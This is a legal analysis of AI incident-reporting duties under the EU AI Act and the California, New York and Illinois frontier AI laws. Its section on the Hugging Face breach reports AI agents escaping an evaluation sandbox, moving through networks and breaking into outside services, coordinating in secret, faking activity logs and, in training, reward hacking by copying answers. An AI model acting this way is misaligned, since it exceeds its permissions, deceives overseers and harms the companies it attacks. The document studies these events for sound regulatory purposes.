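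Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the events at AI labs as the first test of the rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

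### Why a chatbot's help with a weapon usually falls under Article 55

A general chatbot isn't intended for any of the uses that make an AI system high-risk, so Article 73 does not apply to it, even if it walks someone through a step in making a nerve agent. A recruitment assistant is high-risk, but if someone extracted the same chemistry from one, the provider could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that misuse.

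Article 55 applies to the model regardless of the product it runs in. Recital 110 of the Act lists lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a systemic risk of such models, and the Code requires signatories to assess that risk. Under Recital 115, a provider should report when the development or use of its model causes a serious incident. Putting the duty on the model's developer also makes practical sense, because the developer often runs the chatbot and holds the record of the conversation.

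The conversation alone is probably not reportable under Article 55 either, because none of the listed harms has happened yet. If the user releases the agent and people die, the developer has ten days under the Code to report it, starting when it learns that its model was involved. If the police arrest the user beforehand, nobody has to report the near miss, even if the chatbot's instructions were good.

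Some models are outside both duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider of a model below the threshold has no incident duty under Article 55 unless the Commission has designated the model. A model trained only to design proteins may not count as general-purpose, even if it would help a weapon maker more than a chatbot would.

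### When a model fails inside a military system

Suppose a defence contractor builds a targeting system on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The system mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, and several people die. The contractor does not have to report the incident under the Act, because its system serves exclusively military purposes. The model's developer may have to report it, depending on whether the exclusion in Article 2(3), which mentions only "AI systems", also covers the underlying model.

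The wording favours a duty to report. Article 2(1), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately within the Act's scope. The exclusion for scientific research also names models, so the legislators knew how to exclude them when they wanted to. Recital 97 adds that a model is not an AI system on its own. The Court of Justice's narrow reading of a security exclusion in its 2020 telecoms judgments also supports this interpretation. On this reading, the developer remains bound by Article 55 wherever its model is used.

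The best argument against a duty to report comes from the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which refers to an incident or malfunctioning *of an AI system*. If the Act does not apply to the targeting system, arguably its failure is not a serious incident under the Act, and the developer has nothing to report. Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected "in any event", and an army could object that compulsory reports on its operations interfere with those powers. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union further supports the army's position, because it allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

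Relying on the wording alone also leads to a result that nobody is likely to have intended. A company that supplied a model with systemic risk only to a defence ministry would owe the full set of civil duties for the model and none for the system around it.

If a model is also on general sale, the better reading seems to be that incidents must be reported. The argument from the definition in Article 3(49) is weaker than it looks, because the Commission treats that definition as one for systems and looks elsewhere for models. If the relevant incident is the model's failure, the status of the surrounding system should not decide whether it must be reported. Article 346 protects what the state knows, so an army may refuse to hand over its flight logs, but that does not obviously stop a company from reporting what it has learned about its own product. The case for exclusion is considerably stronger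 for a model supplied only to the armed forces. No court has ruled on either situation.

Even if the law is interpreted in favour of reporting, the AI Office might receive little information. An army that runs the model on a closed network may never tell the developer about the failure, and national secrecy law may forbid the developer from passing on what it learns. A developer that is free to report could describe the conditions in which the model failed and omit the place, date and unit. An enemy could still use that description to fool the system, so it matters a great deal who reads the report.

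### Who may read a report

Article 78 requires the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, to protect trade secrets, inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and "public and national security interests". They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55(3) applies the same rules to information about general-purpose models.

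A provider therefore cannot use Article 78, a confidentiality exemption, to avoid filing a report. If it has national security concerns, it can mark parts of the report as sensitive and rely on the authority to protect them.

Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities have extra confidentiality protection. When regulators exchange confidential information about certain high-risk systems these bodies use, they must consult the deployer and the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it, if disclosure would jeopardise public and national security interests. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data. If a police or immigration authority built the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see it.

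In the drowning case, the data protection authority would read the company's report and notify the Commission. An equality body that needed the file for its own work could also ask for it. The Omnibus clarifies that such bodies should ask the market surveillance authority, which must give them access without undue delay. If the AI Office supervises a system and opens proceedings, the company can see the Office's file, except for the Office's correspondence with national authorities. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and the main content of the decision, while taking confidential information into account.

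No such publication rule applies to incident reports themselves. A journalist could request one from the AI Office under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. If disclosure would undermine public security or defence, the Office would have to refuse without weighing the public interest in releasing the report. It would have to weigh that interest if the only objection was harm to a company's commercial interests. National law governs requests to national authorities.

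Regulators can also share confidential information with their counterparts outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 permits authorities to issue warnings, but does not itself require them to. If the AI Office learned that a model had failed in military use, for example, it could warn a hospital that runs the same model without disclosing where the failure happened.

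### When each duty applies

The confidentiality rules and the reporting duty for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not delay the reporting duty for these models, according to the National Law Review.

The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different chapter and the postponement does not mention it. Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 cannot bind any provider.

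In practice, the duty therefore starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including policing and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also postponed. The official reasons for the delay include missing technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked, only some member states, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a single point of contact.

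The Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that follow their own sector's rules, although the draft guidance still lists it among the products under Article 73. The Commission must add matching requirements, including one on incident reporting, to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 111(2) gives providers of older systems more time to comply. If a provider first sold a type of high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to that type only after its design changes significantly. This grace period also covers units of the same type sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if the Toulouse company first sells its software to the border police in the autumn of 2027 and leaves the design largely unchanged, it may not have to report a drowning until the summer of 2030. But few companies leave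 software unchanged for that long, so the duty to report could start earlier, depending on which updates count as significant.

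## When a US state law requires a report

Under the American state laws, whether a developer must report an incident depends on how much computing power was used to train its model and on what the model then did. Unlike the EU AI Act, these laws have no list of high-risk uses. The model need not be on sale, so a failure inside the developer's laboratory can require a report.

A developer can work out its duty with four questions:

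1. Has it trained a frontier model, or begun to? If not, it has no duty to report.
2. Does the event involve one of its frontier models? For smaller models, reporting is voluntary.
3. Does the event match one of the four kinds of critical safety incident? If not, the developer may keep it to itself.
4. Does the incident put anyone in imminent danger? If so, the deadline is 24 hours. Otherwise it is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

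### Which developers and which models

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has trained a frontier model, although neither stage passes the threshold alone.

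Outsiders will often be unable to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of computing power.

A defence contractor that only uses a frontier model has no duty to report. For example, a Virginia contractor that licenses such a model and builds it into software that plans air strikes has not trained a frontier model. Adjusting the model with the contractor's own data would probably not change that, because California's definition depends on the computing power the contractor itself has used or intends to use.

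The company that trained the model may still have to report a failure of the contractor's software, because its duty covers incidents involving its models wherever they run. But the company has to learn of the incident first, and the reporting sections of the three state laws don't require customers to tell it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will require users of high-risk systems to inform the provider.

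Illinois also seems to exclude government agencies that train their own models. The Illinois General Assembly defined "person" as a list of private bodies ending with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a federal laboratory could not be a frontier developer there. SB 53 does not define "person".

Small frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois limits its penalty in the same way and raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations.

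### The four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Critical safety incident | Harm that must have happened | Depends on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft: someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No |
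| Mass harm: a catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

Mass harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

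Under the condition about oversight, a developer must report a $2 billion cyberattack that an AI agent carries out on its own. If a skilled hacker does the same damage while supervising the same model at every step, the developer may not have to report it, because a human was overseeing the model. The developer also may not have to report harm from a military system if an officer approves each strike, whichever government the officer serves.

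The deception category is the only one that can cover a near miss. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", since developers often test whether a model will deceive them, and deception in such a test is not an emergency.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that covers foundation models of any size and includes theft of model weights that damages only property. An employee may therefore be able to warn California's Attorney General about a danger that the company does not have to report.

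### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The law does not specify whether discovery happens when the developer sees the event or only when it concludes that the event qualifies. A company whose lawyers take a month to decide could argue that the 15 days start then.

New York's deadline is harder to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

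When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. The FBI seems to qualify, so the state office might not learn of the incident until it receives the ordinary report.

This rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot has given a user expert help with a nerve agent, and the user seems about to release the agent. Lives are at risk, but because the attack has not happened, the conversation is not yet a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer. These laws would not require the developer to call the police, though it presumably would anyway.

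### Lawful activity of the federal government

All three laws exclude some risks from their definition of catastrophic risk. One exclusion covers information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Another covers harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion relevant to national security covers risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

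This wording changes only the definition of catastrophic risk, so it affects only the incidents that depend on that definition, which are mass harm and deception. It does not exclude federal use of AI from the laws as a whole, because weight theft and loss of control have their own tests, which do not mention catastrophic risk.

Suppose a federal agency runs a frontier model on its own servers, and foreign spies copy the weights and use them in an attack that injures someone. The developer must report the theft once it learns of it, even though the agency was using the model lawfully. If the agency's model instead escapes human control and injures a technician, the developer must report that too. A single injury makes either incident reportable, but a cyberattack that the federal government intended would not be reportable even if it did $5 billion of damage.

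There are sensible reasons for the text as it stands. The government does not set out to cause a theft or a loss of control, so reporting one need not reveal what the government intended. The developer also needs to fix the fault for its other customers. Still, the result may seem strange, and a federal lawyer could argue that the legislatures meant not to regulate federal operations at all.

Accidents that cause mass harm are harder to classify. Suppose an agency lawfully sends an AI agent to probe a foreign network, and the agent strays into an American hospital chain's network and does $1.5 billion of damage. On a broad reading, the exclusion applies because the risk came from a lawful operation. On a narrower reading, it doesn't, because the agency had authority to probe the foreign network but not to shut down hospitals. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes,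 which favours the narrower reading of the exclusion. If the agent was out of control and a patient was harmed, the loss-of-control category would apply on either reading.

The exclusion covers only the US federal government, not a state police force, a National Guard unit under its governor's command or an allied army. It is less clear whether contractors are covered. The EU's military exclusion applies whatever type of entity is involved, but the state laws have no such wording. A company carrying out a federal operation on an agency's orders could reasonably argue that the activity is the government's. Its case would be weaker if it were only developing a product it hoped to sell to the agency.

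### Who decides whether an activity is lawful

None of the definitions specifies who decides whether an agency acted lawfully. In practice the developer decides first, because it has to choose whether to file. It will rarely have the necessary facts, since the orders behind a military or intelligence operation are usually secret, as is much of the legal advice. The developer would probably rely on the agency's assurance that the operation was lawful, and it does not have to tell the state that it has relied on the exclusion.

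SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no procedure for deciding whether a developer should have filed a report. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report, and a court would then have to decide whether the exclusion applied, but the Attorney General must first learn of the incident. The federal government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The case might then end without a ruling on whether the failure to report was lawful.

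The laws also do not specify which body of law the activity must comply with. A strike could be properly authorized under American law and still violate international law. A developer would naturally choose the reading that does not require it to report, and a court would probably be reluctant to judge a military operation under international law in a dispute over whether a state report was required.

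If a court finds an operation unlawful two years afterwards, the exclusion never applied. The developer could argue that it had no reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred until the ruling, so the 72-hour reporting period in New York or Illinois started only then. That seems fair if the developer asked the agency and received a plausible answer, but the state would learn of the incident long after it could have acted.

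### When a federal contract overrides California's law

Separately, under Section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer.

Unlike the exclusion for federal activity, this clause applies to the whole act, so it can override the duty to report theft of model weights or loss of control, and possibly the whistleblower protections. It also requires only that the contract conflict with the act, not that anyone show the government acted lawfully.

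SB 53 does not define a strict conflict. The natural meaning is that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act:

- If a contract forbids the developer to disclose any incident outside the agency, the conflict is strict.
- If it requires the agency's approval before disclosure, there is no strict conflict unless the agency refuses or fails to answer before the deadline.
- If it bans only the disclosure of classified information, the developer can probably still file a report that leaves such information out.
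- If it does not mention disclosure, there is no conflict.

The words "to the extent" matter in the third case because California's form is short enough that a developer could often complete it without naming the agency or the operation.

The clause covers only contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a developer sells its model to a defence contractor, which then supplies an army system, a secrecy term in the agreement between the two companies does not count, because neither is a federal entity. The developer would need its own federal contract, or another federal rule that overrides state law.

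The clause can protect more than military secrets. The parties whose incident would otherwise be reported to the state write the contract, and section 5(d) does not require its secrecy term to serve national security. A civilian department could agree to the same term to avoid embarrassment. SB 53 also does not require the developer to tell the state that such a contract exists.

Illinois does not appear to have copied the clause. The operative sections of its engrossed bill (the version with amendments written in) repeat SB 53's neighbouring rule that the act's duties add to those under other laws, but contain no exception for federal contracts. New York's list of exceptions, in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), covers academic research at accredited universities and the state's Empire AI research consortium, but not federal contracts. A similar limit could still appear in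 the New York act's separate sections on duties and scope.

Without such a clause, a developer could still argue that federal law overrides state law, for instance when a report would reveal classified information. An ordinary confidentiality term in a contract would be a weaker basis for that argument. The same federal contract could therefore excuse a developer from reporting in California but not in Illinois.

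### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known test of these definitions so far arose from an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 that did not involve the armed forces. The company was measuring how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access.

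The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found and exploited an unknown flaw in that service. They then moved from computer to computer through the company's research network until they reached one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

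The incident also involved outside companies other than Hugging Face. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the agents first used a customer's exposed access point at Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, as a staging post. OpenAI later reported that the agents had got into four accounts at four external services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data.

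Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

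Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports later findings that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some received rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task.

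The public account still has gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company had responded.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

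On the known facts, this is clearly right for three of the four categories. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but no one died or suffered bodily injury. The damage was far below $1 billion.

Deception is a closer question. Arnold and Llerena split this category into three conditions and doubted in July that the breach met all of them:

- The models must have used deceptive techniques against their developer. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
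- The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. They thought the breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

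METR's findings, published in August, make the first condition much easier to satisfy, because an agent that fakes its own activity log is deceiving whoever monitors it. On the second condition, KQED goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, and this one was designed to test hacking rather than deception.

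So the case rests on catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But there is no clear link to mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. One could argue that 700 agents able to break into a well-defended company make such damage materially more likely, or reply that they were looking for test answers and that Hugging Face stopped them. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but it is less obvious than he suggested in his testimony, especially after METR's report.

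The New York and Illinois reporting duties had not yet taken effect. Their definitions match California's, so they probably would not have required a report either, though any required report would have been due sooner. California had no right to a report because too little harm had occurred, and none of the national security limits affected this result.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI told the European AI Office about the breach, which Herbosch and his co-author consider reportable under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released,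 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That would help a company argue that it had no duty to report.

The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

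OpenAI has been uneven in reporting its other incidents to the EU. It filed a formal incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, a breakout that outside researchers discovered, but filed none for another incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a report to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident, so OpenAI formally reported to the EU an event it had no duty to report to California, its home state.

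### The dispute over the threshold

Most of California's reporting duty applies only after mass harm or injury, so Arnold and Llerena argue that reports will mostly repeat what the government already knows. The deception category avoids that problem, but a developer owes a report only after establishing that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, and officials need reports to find out such things. Arnold and Llerena would at least require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

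A related complaint is that nobody outside the companies knows how often models escape. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures at the time, though other companies may have had them too. Some information has since emerged, but not through SB 53's reporting duty. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

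The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Whichever side is right, a reporting duty could have supplied facts within days that take longer to obtain by subpoena.

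The main defence of the threshold comes from the Office of Emergency Services, whose spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. This defence has some merit, because an office that receives a report of every minor sandbox escape might overlook the serious ones, and "loss of control" is vague enough that cautious lawyers would report a great deal. But 80 of California's short forms from one of the largest developers would hardly overwhelm a state agency.

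State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill of his that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He was judging his own work while running for Congress, so his view of SB 1047 deserves some caution. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made a more modest claim, that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to begin setting up mandatory audits and requiring further measures against loss of control.

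In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

In response to the critics, Newsom's office said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so a lower threshold would have to come from the legislature.

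## What the states keep from the public

When a developer files a critical safety incident report in California, nobody outside government has a right to read it. In SB 53, the California Legislature exempted three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets anyone request a state agency's files:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services
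- summaries of the catastrophic risks a large developer finds in its internal use of its own models, normally sent to the office every three months
- reports from employees who warn about their company

The exemption has no conditions. The office does not have to show that releasing a report would do harm, and the exemption does not lapse when the incident is over. It also seems to cover reports from members of the public, who file under the same section of the act. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's portal, which accepts reports confidentially from both developers and the public. A person who files a report can still tell a newspaper what they saw, and a developer can publish its own report.

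Whether the office may choose to publish a report is less clear. Exemptions from the Public Records Act generally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not forbid its release. But SB 53 lists the bodies officials may send reports to, all of them in government, and a cautious official would probably treat that list as complete.

The exemption may not cover the 24-hour warning that a developer must give when lives are at risk. A developer that warns a city fire department has not submitted a report to the Office of Emergency Services, so the fire department would need another legal ground to withhold the warning from a journalist.

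### The finding behind California's exemption

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to government records. A statute that limits this right must include findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection. In SB 53's one-sentence finding, the Legislature reasoned that releasing any of the three kinds of document might endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident".

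The finding does not mention national security or trade secrets, although both appear elsewhere in the act. It is a stronger argument for withholding some reports than for withholding all of them. For example, a report that a model's weights were stolen on 3 March and that a guard was hurt may contain nothing dangerous. The best defence of the blanket rule is that separating safe reports from dangerous ones is risky, and a court might well defer to the legislature on that.

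The finding applies least well to the internal-use summaries, which describe risks rather than incidents, so there is usually no response to compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill required developers to disclose their assessments of these risks publicly. Amendments to address opponents' concerns replaced that duty with confidential summaries to the state, so this part of the exemption looks more like a political concession than a security measure.

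### How New York and Illinois differ

| Document | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies | Exempt |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Exempt | Exempt, with a doubtful cross-reference | Exempt |
| Employee reports | Exempt | No exemption in the reporting section | Exempt, with a wrong cross-reference |
| Unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | No audit duty | No exemption in the reporting section | Exempt |
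| First annual summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

New York's exemption still applies to a report after the state office passes it to another government body. California's text does not mention copies sent to other bodies. This omission could matter for a report sent to the legislature, because a separate law governs access to the legislature's records.

Both newer laws appear to contain drafting errors. The New York State Senate text exempts internal-use assessments made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them to the state is in section 1422. Section 1421, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, does require developers to describe how they assess internal risks, so a court could probably still apply the exemption. The Illinois error is harder to justify. The Illinois General Assembly exempted employee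 reports "made under Section 30", but the rules on those reports are in Section 20, and Section 30 only preserves duties under other laws. A judge would probably correct the reference, but an employee deciding whether to make a report might not want to rely on that.

Illinois has more to exempt because it requires more documents. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's Freedom of Information Act exempts any unredacted version of the report that officials hold, as well as the auditor's notes and working papers.

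The developer normally sends the state only the redacted copy of the report, but the Attorney General may obtain the full version in an investigation. Without this exemption, a competitor could then request the full report from the Attorney General's office, and developers would have a stronger reason to resist handing it over.

### Redacting what a developer must publish

Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, but all three laws let a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction.

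Suppose a framework explains how a company tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The company removes the test questions because they would show a weapon maker which steps matter most. In their place, it could write that it removed two paragraphs of biology test questions for public safety. Readers would then know roughly what is missing and why, and an outside biologist could argue that two paragraphs was too much.

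The company might be unable to write even that much if the redacted passage described a classified test by a federal agency. The laws require a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The more sensitive the national security concern, the less the company has to explain, so a reader cannot tell whether the reason for the redaction is a good one.

No official has to approve a redaction in advance, and the redaction provisions give readers no way to challenge one. In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", which arguably includes a document with unnecessary redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence for such a case. But the redaction clause doesn't entitle the state to inspect the original on request, so the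 Attorney General would have to use other investigative powers to see it.

In Illinois, independent auditors provide some outside check because they see the unredacted versions. The developer may, on national security and certain other grounds, make them read on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. An auditor could still notice that a company had labelled an embarrassing passage a security risk. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

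### What an annual summary can reveal

For most people, the annual summaries will be the only official account of the incident reports. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code makes the first due on 1 January 2027 and another due each year after. The summaries go to the legislature and the governor, but they aren't among the documents exempt from disclosure, so the public should be able to obtain them.

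California's summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed since its last summary. New York and Illinois also ask for recommended changes to the law and anything else relevant to the safety of frontier models. All three states must leave out information that would compromise public safety, US national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must also leave out information that another law prohibits them from disclosing.

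Aggregation protects individual companies when there are many incidents to combine, but the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that there may be only one or two a year.

In a year with only one report, adding up the figures hides nothing, because the total and the average are both that report's own figures. If the incident was a cyberattack that did $1.4 billion of damage, the press will already have covered it, and readers will know which company the summary describes. The summary would mainly confirm that the company filed its report.

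If the single incident was a model deceiving its developer, the summary could be the first public sign of it. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with the state. If that list had eight names, including the developer involved, the public could narrow the source down to eight companies, and each of the other seven could narrow it down to seven by ruling itself out. Legislators would learn that some model had deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, but not which model it was or whether the developer had fixed the problem.

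When a summary combines the damage from two incidents, a developer that knows the damage from its own can work out the damage from the other. If the total is $3.4 billion and its own incident did $1.2 billion of damage, it can subtract to learn that the other did $2.2 billion. If one of the incidents was in the news, anyone can do the same subtraction.

An office that wanted to prevent this could remove the damage figures, then the incident type, and then any mention of whether the incident involved internal use. Health statisticians often suppress any count below about ten for similar reasons. If California applied such a rule, its summary might contain no figures for years.

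The laws also don't require the office to disclose when it omits an incident on national security grounds, although a developer that redacts part of its framework must normally describe the redaction. Legislators may therefore be unable to tell whether any incidents were left out.

Readers may learn more from the three summaries together than from any one alone. Because the states define critical safety incidents identically, a developer will usually have to report the same event to all three, and each office will decide separately what to omit. For example, California might disclose the type of incident, while New York might disclose the month. If an office recommended changing the law after a year with one incident, the recommendation would also give readers a hint of what had gone wrong.

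These summaries will come late. If a developer reports an incident in January 2027, California and New York may not mention it until January 2028, and Illinois may not do so until January 2029.

California's first summary may well list no incidents. The Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. At the hearing in August 2026, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. A count of zero could mean that no incident qualified or that developers failed to report those that did. Legislators could still compare it with the more than 80 losses of control alleged in the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI and ask whether the threshold is too high.

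### What employees may disclose, and to whom

Employees are another route by which the state can learn of an incident, including one that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who takes certain concerns to one of four recipients:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
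- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem

Illinois also protects employees who report to its emergency management agency. California's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. An employee who used that office's public portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Neither state's list includes journalists or legislators.

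A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The amendments that the Assembly committee described removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties would also have to use the general law.

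The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act's rules for frontier developers. The same late amendments excluded lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 repeats this exclusion in its whistleblower chapter.

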